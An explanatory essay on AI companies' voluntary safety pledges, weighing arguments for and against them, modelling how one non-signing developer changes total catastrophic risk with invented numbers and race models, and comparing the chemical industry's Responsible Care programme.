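# Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies: whether they reduce catastrophic risk, and what changes when a major developer stays out

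## What the companies promise, and the arguments for and against

Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies are public promises about how a company will test, guard and sometimes hold back its most capable AI models where no law requires it. Seven American companies made the first prominent set to the White House in July 2023. More have followed, the latest in the first week of December 2026. Supporters say these promises make a catastrophe less likely. Critics say that companies word them loosely and drop them when they become inconvenient, and that people who believe the promises may stop asking for laws. Some developers never sign, which may matter a great deal or very little, depending on who they are.

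A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, caused either by people misusing a model or by the model's own behavior. California's frontier AI law defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" arising from a frontier developer's work (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Other harms, such as biased output or lost privacy, fall outside the term, but companies often promise to address both kinds in one document. The eight White House commitments of 2023, for example, range from testing for biological and chemical dangers to watermarking images (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025), so a company can keep its watermarking commitment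 without reducing catastrophic risk.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required the company to make. The company may still be under pressure, and may well make the promise because it fears future regulation. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes an American system in which the companies regulate themselves with President Trump's approval. Yet within weeks of that approval, his administration told the companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional".

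### Three forms of promise

The simplest voluntary commitment is a company's own safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. The company also judges its own compliance. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, developers define what safety means, test themselves against that definition, interpret the results and revise the commitments on their own. The study also notes that several developers have delayed or restricted a model after internal tests, so the frameworks do have some effect.

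In a joint pledge, several companies sign one text, usually at a government's invitation. Nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 together with nine governments. The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways to shut those models down, according to the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

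An industry body goes further, because it has its own standards and someone to apply them. This is full self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules for its members and does any checking of compliance itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, the idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the self-regulator that oversees American brokers. He wanted it to test the most powerful systems before release and to be funded mostly by the industry. The three companies hoped to open it by early 2027, without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported.

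### The case for

A promise gives outsiders a standard to hold a developer to. Once a company has promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities, an employee can object if it releases one untested, a customer can ask for the results and a journalist can report that there are none. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies on the White House commitments only because they had a written text to turn into 30 yes-or-no questions. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could also enforce a company's public promises. Outsiders can do little to hold a company to a promise they can't read. In August 2026 the White House and a select group of companies went over a voluntary scheme for vetting models before release, but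 the White House had no plans to publish the terms, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

Promises can also spread working practices between companies. A firm that has never run a red team (people who attack a model to find out how it fails) can copy one that has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to create a public store of test protocols and results in a standard format, so that people can compare models. Agreements on government testing have also spread. OpenAI and Anthropic first made theirs in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI developer, part of SpaceX since February 2026) followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps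 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Companies can also make voluntary commitments faster than legislatures can pass laws. California's SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026. This was about two and a half years after the first White House commitments, and the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. But companies may not act on a pledge as quickly as they sign it. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord, a two-page promise of internal controls and outside audits, on 29 September 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. The two sides did not agree on deadlines until 3 December, when they set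 the end of that month for hiring external auditors, among other deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The last argument in favour is that pledges make it easier to write laws. Legislators regulating a new technology can start from duties that companies have already tried, instead of having to define untested ones. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which some were already doing voluntarily, and to describe in it how they incorporate the industry's agreed best practices, according to the bill summary at CalMatters. The White House signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The Dumfries House Principles, however, were not designed to shape future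 regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). AI companies helped to write those principles, which King Charles III presented on 4 December 2026.

### The case against

Companies may break their promises, or word them so vaguely that nobody can tell whether they kept them. In 2023 they promised to "protect children" and to empower their trust and safety teams, without saying what would count as enough. When two researchers on Wang and colleagues' team separately scored the same companies on the same questions, their scores differed about a quarter of the time, and they attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. If careful readers with a rubric cannot agree whether a company kept its word, an employee or a regulator will struggle to prove that it did not, which weakens the first argument in favour.

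A promise may also reassure people without cause. Wang and colleagues warn that it can create the illusion of significant action at a company that has changed nothing. An empty promise adds to the risk only if someone believes it and becomes less careful, such as a customer that skips its own checks or a minister who moves on to other business. Critics tend to assert that this happens rather than measure how often it does.

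The third objection is that pledges weaken the demand for law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would keep to self-regulation after the White House accord. Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up. It is hard, though, to show that a pledge caused the absence of law. VandeHei and Allen write that Trump had no interest in new regulation in any case. If so, the accord filled a gap that already existed. Both this objection and the fourth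 argument in favour depend on what legislators would have passed if the companies had promised nothing, which is unknown.

Finally, restraint may let less careful rivals take the lead. If a developer spends three months on extra tests, or withholds a model, its competitors have more time to win its customers and hire its engineers. This is called risk displacement, because risk moves with the work, customers or staff that go from restrained developers to unrestrained ones. But a pledge so vague that signatories carry on as before doesn't put them at a disadvantage, so it can't cause displacement. A critic therefore can't press both this objection and the first one, that pledges are empty, at full strength against the same pledge.

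### Why a signature proves little

Suppose four developers are asked to pledge to red-team every model before release. Alder, which has red-teamed its models for years, signs. Birch signs and hires its first red team because of the pledge. Cedar signs and changes nothing. Dogwood red-teams every model but never signs. Counting signatures gives three successes (Alder, Birch and Cedar), and counting companies that red-team also gives three (Alder, Birch and Dogwood). The pledge changed only Birch's conduct, and finding that out requires asking what each company would have done without it.

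Companies sometimes promise things they would probably have done anyway. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, as they had promised, but Wang and colleagues observe that the market rewards companies for doing so. The companies that signed first also scored higher than those that signed two months later. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act by the time they were scored, so the researchers suspect that the commitments already fitted the early signers' business better, which may also be why those companies signed.

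AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter commentary hostile to the White House accord, goes further and argues that every signatory already operated all the controls the accord asks for. That is probably too strong, since the signatories would hardly need a December deadline for hiring external auditors if they all already had suitable ones. Even an accurate finding of "no change" would not show that the accord had no effect, because a promise can work by keeping a practice in place. If a company kept up its testing under pressure from a rival because it had promised to, outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that would have kept testing anyway.

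The best evidence that a commitment changed a company's conduct would be an act against its commercial interest, such as delaying a release or turning away a customer, that the company can trace to its promise. Comparing a company before and after it signs is weaker evidence, since models, public opinion and the law all change in the meantime. Comparing signatories with non-signatories (developers outside a commitment, whatever the reason) is difficult because companies choose whether to sign, so the two groups may have differed already. Wang and colleagues propose something more modest, a public report six months after each pledge on what the company did about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge what changed. Even if conduct did change, one would still need to show that the change lowered catastrophic risk.

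### Three ways of being outside

A developer may have refused to sign, as Meta did in 2025 with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Or the organisers may have left out a developer that was willing, or at least available, to join. The planners of the three-company standards body did not expect its first round of assessments to cover Meta or many makers of open-weight models, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their makers cannot recall them. It is also possible that nobody asked the developer to sign. The six companies in the White House accord are all American, and presumably no one in Washington put the text to a Chinese developer. Organisers can ask Chinese developers, though, and one of them, Zhipu.ai, signed the pledge at the Seoul summit in 2024.

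The remedy for a company's absence depends on why it didn't sign. A company that refused has to be persuaded to sign or bound by law, while the organisers can admit one they left out or invite one they never approached. A list of signatories doesn't show which remedy applies. Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported on it, but the call was still open to new signatories, so their absence did not amount to a refusal.

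People who argue about companies that stay out also tend to confuse damage to reputations with catastrophic risk. Staying out may make a company look careless or make the pledge look hollow. Whether it raises the chance of a catastrophe depends on how capable the company's models are, how it handles them and how much business moves to it. A company that loudly refuses a pledge but tests its models as thoroughly as any signatory hurts its reputation and adds little danger. There is more danger when a company releases a powerful open-weight model with weak safeguards, though it may suffer no embarrassment if nobody thought to invite it to sign.

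The table below lists the main joint promises and agreements by date. It omits the companies' own frameworks, which they revise often, and the European code, which companies sign to show that they comply with a binding law.

| Date | Commitment | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments, first round | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Wang and colleagues |
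| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from May 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies, including xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai | Wang and colleagues |
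| July 2024 | White House commitments, third round | Apple | Wang and colleagues |
| 2024 and May 2026 | Testing agreements with the US government | Anthropic and OpenAI, then Google, Microsoft and xAI | Axios |
| August 2026 | White House scheme for vetting models before release, terms unpublished | Open to selected companies | Fortune |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Infosecurity Magazine |
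| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Government.nl |
| 3 December 2026 | First deadlines under the White House accord | Frontier developers in the accord | Political Wire |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI sent executives to the launch | The National |

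## How much one outsider changes the total risk

A pledge can still be worth having when one developer stays out. How much of its value survives depends on that developer's share of the risk, and on whether the others' restraint makes it more dangerous than before. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe over some period, such as the next ten years. Developer i then avoids one with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one company makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that every developer avoids one is the product of these terms. The total risk P is the rest:

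P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

### A worked example

Nobody knows the real values of pᵢ, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five developers each run a risk of 2%. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If all five sign a pledge that halves their risk, the total falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one stays out and remains at 2%, the total falls to 5.9%. The pledge then removes 3.7 percentage points of risk instead of 4.7, or about 80% of the full benefit.

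If the outsider is instead the riskiest of the five, at 6%, the total risk before any pledge is 13.3%. Four signatures reduce it to 9.7%, and a fifth would reduce it to 6.8%, so four achieve only about 55% of the reduction that five would. The fifth signature would remove 2.9 points, three times as much as when the outsider was as careful as everyone else, which gives the organisers more reason to seek it.

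| Invented case | No pledge | Four sign | All five sign | Outsider's own risk at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider starts at 2% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 4.9% | about 5.9% |
| Outsider starts at 6% | 13.3% | 9.7% | 6.8% | about 9.7% |

The last column allows for risk displacement, which may raise the outsider's own risk. If an outsider's risk rises from 6% to about 9.7%, it cancels the whole gain from the pledge, and any further rise means the pledge has increased the total risk. In both rows, the outsider's risk has to rise by nearly four percentage points to cancel the gain, which is roughly the combined reduction from the four signatories.

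Whether that is plausible depends on how careless the outsider is. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a developer's risk is proportional to its business. If the outsider's risk starts at 2%, the signatories would have to lose about nine-tenths of their business to it before the gain disappeared. If it starts at 6%, they would have to lose only about 18%, because every customer who leaves goes from a company with a 1% risk to one with a 6% risk. Displacement is therefore a weak objection when the outsider is about as careful as the signatories were before they signed, and a serious one when it is reckless. The assumption of proportional risk is doubtful, though, because a thousand extra customers may add little to the chance that a company loses control of a model, apart from helping to pay for the next one.

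### What the arithmetic assumes

Halving each signatory's risk is the most generous assumption. If the pledge cuts that risk by only a tenth, four signatures lower the total from 9.6% to 8.9%. An outsider whose risk rose from 2% to 2.8% would cancel that reduction, though such a weak pledge should shift little risk to the outsider.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers fail independently. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways, so several might fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, any flaw that gets past a careful developer also gets past every less careful one, and the total risk equals the risk of the least careful developer. With five developers at 2%, the total is 2%, and it stays at 2% when four of them halve their risk, so the outsider cancels the entire benefit. Real developers presumably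 lie between this case and full independence, so the 80% is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

The example also leaves out what firms learn from each other. If the signatories publish their tests and safeguards, and the outsider copies enough of them to cut its own risk from 6% to 5%, the total risk falls from 9.7% to 8.7% even though the outsider hasn't signed. But an outsider may equally copy the signatories' capability advances and none of their precautions.

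### When one release is enough

The formula suits accidents that each developer might cause separately, but other hazards need only one source. If one company publishes the weights of a model that can break into computer systems, attackers can use it even if four other companies keep theirs private. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to AI development, for the idea that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 20% chance of releasing such a model. The chance that at least one does is 67%. If four of them reliably hold back, it drops to 20%. If the fifth is certain to release, it is 100% whatever the others promise, and their restraint can only delay the release until the fifth catches up.

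That delay is currently a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models.

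The gap has been wider in hacking, where it matters more for catastrophic risk. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

Suppose the signatories promise to withhold a dangerous capability for a year. An outsider six months behind them will supply it after six months, so withholding it for the other six protects nobody from it. The real delay may be longer than the measured one. Raschka notes that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The largest open-weight models also need more hardware than most people who download them have. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's set-up for running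 Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI chips. If outsiders train partly on the output of closed models, withholding those models would slow the outsiders down too.

In April 2026, AISI said that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, represented one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In August, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. When Anthropic tested both on writing working attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). So on this one test, the capability stayed scarce for about four months. Separately, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

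AISI treats the four-month gap between the best closed models and comparable open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in concluding in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight progress left little to argue about. But the gap is less useful where the danger is biological, because four months is long enough to patch a good deal of software but much too short to prepare a country for a new pathogen.

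The total risk also depends on how the outsider behaves once it has caught up. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For misuse, the table row with the riskier outsider therefore looks more realistic. However, Zhipu is an outsider only to some pledges, because it signed the ones made at Seoul.

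### How rivals respond to one another

The analysis so far assumes that each developer chooses its precautions without regard to the others. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who respond to one another in a race where only the winner counts. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

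Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases lowering safety only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%.

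In this example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. Adding a team usually raises the risk too, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

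The model does not include a pledge, but one can be added. Suppose that four of the five teams with an 80% chance of disaster commit to complete safety. The fifth can then get ahead by giving up a little safety instead of a lot. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.61, which wins it the race about 59% of the time and leaves about a 23% chance of disaster. The race would be perfectly safe if the fifth team also committed, but the other four still remove about 70% of the danger, partly because their restraint lets the fifth take fewer risks. This works only while the four keep a promise that each would gain by breaking.

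Voluntary commitments may fail if developers fear that a rival will never stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each rather halt a dangerous technology if the other also halts, but neither is sure whether the other would ever stop. Both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium when trust is low, but two firms willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high. A developer that publicly refuses all restraint could therefore do more harm by leading signatories to keep racing than through its own models. However, the refuser is half the industry in this model, which doesn't show how four firms would respond to a fifth that refused.

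Another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, danger arises when the most advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is great enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader may pause out of self-interest while a firm that is behind races to catch up. The firm behind adds no risk until it draws level, because only the most advanced capability counts. This contradicts the formula at the start, in which every developer adds some risk. The assumption that only the leader matters may be more accurate for loss of control over the most powerful systems, and a developer six months behind would then be a minor worry. It fits misuse of released weights poorly, because there a developer six months behind can do plenty of damage. Fudenberg and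 Koh also found that firms pace themselves less readily when they can hide their internal progress, since a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone reacts.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such races. It put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but built up a risk of 10%, 60% or 90% to the player's own winnings. Players' early choices, their opponents' behavior and the fear of falling behind all drove unsafe play, and taste for risk alone could not explain it. This fits the idea that an outsider leads other developers to act less safely, although people playing for their own winnings are in a very different position from a company's board.

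### Pledges that enforce themselves

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties for decades. No world government can make a country sign a treaty or keep its word, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, with every member better off inside than out. *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, by Barrett, separates compliance (members doing what they promised) from participation (countries joining at all). Countries comply with most of the treaties they sign. One explanation is that, like some AI companies, they only promise what they would have done anyway.

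Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a pledge lowers a developer's payoff by 2.5 units, and that each signatory's restraint raises the payoff of every developer, including those that don't sign, by 1 unit. If all five developers sign, each gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If one leaves, it gets 4, and the other four still get 1.5 each by keeping the pledge, so it leaves. A second developer then leaves too, because it would get 3 outside the pledge and only 1.5 inside. The remaining three get 0.5 each. If a third left, the last two would each lose 0.5 by keeping the pledge and would give it up. The third would then get nothing, so it stays. The pledge ends up with three signatories out of five, although every developer would prefer five signatories to none.

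A minimum-participation clause is meant to prevent this unravelling. Almost all international environmental treaties take effect only once a set number of countries have ratified them (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, 2015). If the pledge above needs all five signatures, a developer gets 0 instead of 4 by refusing, so it signs. A promise that takes effect only if other developers do the same is called a conditional commitment. It gives every developer a veto, which a sincere refuser can use to block the pledge. The clause may also not be credible, because once one developer has refused, the other four would each gain 1.5 by dropping the clause and going ahead. A developer that foresees this will still refuse. Conditions also don't help much if the parties can break their word afterwards, and *Combating climate change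 with matching-commitment agreements* calls such promises "cheap talk".

Outside pressure can make joining worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, included a threat to ban trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out. Barrett argues that countries believed the threat because of leakage, the movement of production to non-members, which gave members a selfish reason to punish outsiders. Signatories of an AI pledge who are losing customers to an outsider likewise have a motive to press for sanctions against it, though governments, cloud providers or large customers would have to impose them. The small number of frontier developers also helps, since in Barrett (1994) self-enforcing agreements achieved little once many countries shared the resource.

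Organisers can instead weaken the text until everyone signs. Barrett describes the choice as between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. For climate change he leans towards the broad kind, because cutting emissions gets cheaper overall as more countries join. The first worked example favours the narrow kind. If four of the five developers each halve their 2% risk, the total falls to 5.9%. A text that all five sign would have to cut each developer's risk by about 40% to do as well. If it cut each risk by a tenth, the total would be 8.7%. But for a hazard that any one developer can release, a shallow promise from the fifth developer may be worth more than a deeper one from the other four.

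### What a refusal reveals

A pledge shallow enough for every developer to sign also gives nobody any information about who is careful, so a list of signatories can be more useful when it is incomplete. Suppose five of ten developers are careful and five are careless. If all ten sign a mild pledge, the chance that a given signatory is careful is still 50%. If the pledge is demanding enough that three of the careless developers refuse, five of the seven signatories are careful, and the chance rises to 71%. Regulators then know which developers to inspect first, and cautious customers know which to avoid.

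Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, built this idea into a model of an AI race. They started from an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and costs more than unsafe development. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, everybody would be better off safe, but developers who copy their most successful rivals end up unsafe. Han and colleagues then let two developers agree beforehand to be safe. Developers who break the agreement are slowed down as punishment, while those who refuse to sign go unpunished. In the lower part of the risk range, the most successful strategy was to sign, be safe with a partner who also signed, and punish cheats. Where punishing cheats hurt the punisher too much, developers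 who signed and then cut corners survived, so a customer could again learn little from a signature.

Refusals to sign can also mislead. In the model, the developers that did best at higher levels of risk were always safe but never signed anything. A real company might do the same if its lawyers disliked the wording. If a developer never had the chance to sign, its absence is no evidence of how safe it is.

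Two features of the model limit how well it applies to catastrophes. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. The model also has only two players, so if one refuses, no pledge exists. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave in much the same way, but Barrett sees a huge difference between two players and three in games of this kind, because a third player can undermine an agreement that two could sustain.

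In the model, the successful signatory also responds to a refusal by dropping its own precautions. Some AI companies' safety policies allow a similar response through competitor clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. In the first worked example, if all four signatories reacted this way, the total risk would rise from 5.9% back to 9.6%, even though the outsider had become no more dangerous.

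## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies have run a voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, since 1989. Researchers have been able to compare members with non-members over many years because the US government records pollution and serious accidents at chemical plants, whereas no comparable records exist for AI developers.

### What the members promised

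In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll at between 3,000 and 10,000, though other estimates are higher. The disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that only people living near a plant distinguished one company from another. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled realising that his firm could have "the best performance in the world" and still suffer from another company's accident.

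The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning. The codes prescribed procedures but left the results to each company, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but no amount was specified, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

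Each company assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. At first companies had no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the figures knew how any one company was doing, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it never expelled anyone. Competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other, and a trade association depends on its members' fees. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In *Policing Pollution* (1994), Gunningham already warned of collective action problems, which arise because every company benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it does its share of the work.

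### Who joined

If careless companies can easily join a scheme, they may be the keenest to do so, because they have the most to hide and the most to gain from looking respectable. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox looked for it in data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same industry.

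Members were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members. They tended to work in more polluting lines of business, and they released more pollution than expected for those lines. According to the argument in the previous section, a demanding pledge can separate careful developers from careless ones. Responsible Care was undemanding, and membership was on average a slight sign of dirtier production, so customers who took it as a sign of clean production would have been misled.

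This doesn't prove that dirty companies joined to hide. The first participants were already in the association when it adopted the programme, many presumably for its lobbying. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the programme afterwards, nor of clean firms out of it. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. When a safety promise is part of membership in a lobbying body, a company may sign more because it wants the lobbying than because it is safe.

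### Pollution: no improvement, and perhaps harm

King and Lenox found no sign that members cleaned up faster than non-members after 1989. In their simpler analyses, members improved more slowly. When they allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate then depended only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to try to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. One of their methods relies on companies joining as a whole, while pollution occurs at individual plants. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in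 New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, but that pressure has no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana then pollute more or less than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is a plausible cause.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting theirs by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain because the method fails if cleaner technology spreads from one of a company's plants to another. The earlier version of the study, which covered fewer plants, also found no average effect in most of its analyses and a rise of 7–9% in pollution per employee in several others. It is much safer to conclude that the programme failed to reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by 16%.

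King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, which is a plausible reason why Responsible Care might have raised pollution. A member facing a lawsuit or an angry town could point to the programme as evidence of good practice and, under less pressure, spend less on cleaning up. This is close to the fear that AI pledges reassure people without cause. However, the studies measured pollution, not whether regulators or neighbours had eased their pressure on members.

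The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox found that improvement sped up after 1989 among non-members but not among members. One explanation they offer is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members misses part of the programme's benefit, because it also influenced firms that never joined. But in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the general clean-up mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

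### Accidents: a better record

The same two researchers reached a very different result on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership cut accidents by 69.3%. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, of which there were 304.

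In the raw figures, however, members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the study. But members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with. To allow for this, the researchers looked for something that made a company more likely to join without affecting its accidents, and chose the share of its pollution made up of hazardous air pollutants, which the law already required it to cut. A company with a large share could satisfy the programme's pollution code at little extra cost, so it had more reason to join. The researchers think the share has no direct effect on accidents because the equipment for capturing these pollutants does little to prevent explosions or falls.

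| Accidents per 100 members' plants a year | Estimate without the programme | Estimate with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Process-safety accidents, or accidents linked to breaches of the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60, not statistically significant |

The sizes of these effects are hard to believe. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, yet the model predicts that without the programme the subset would have been larger than the whole. It also predicts that members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually had. The main result is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a cut of roughly 30%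 when set against members' actual accident rate. They estimate that this would still be worth about $180 million a year, and both methods point to a reduction.

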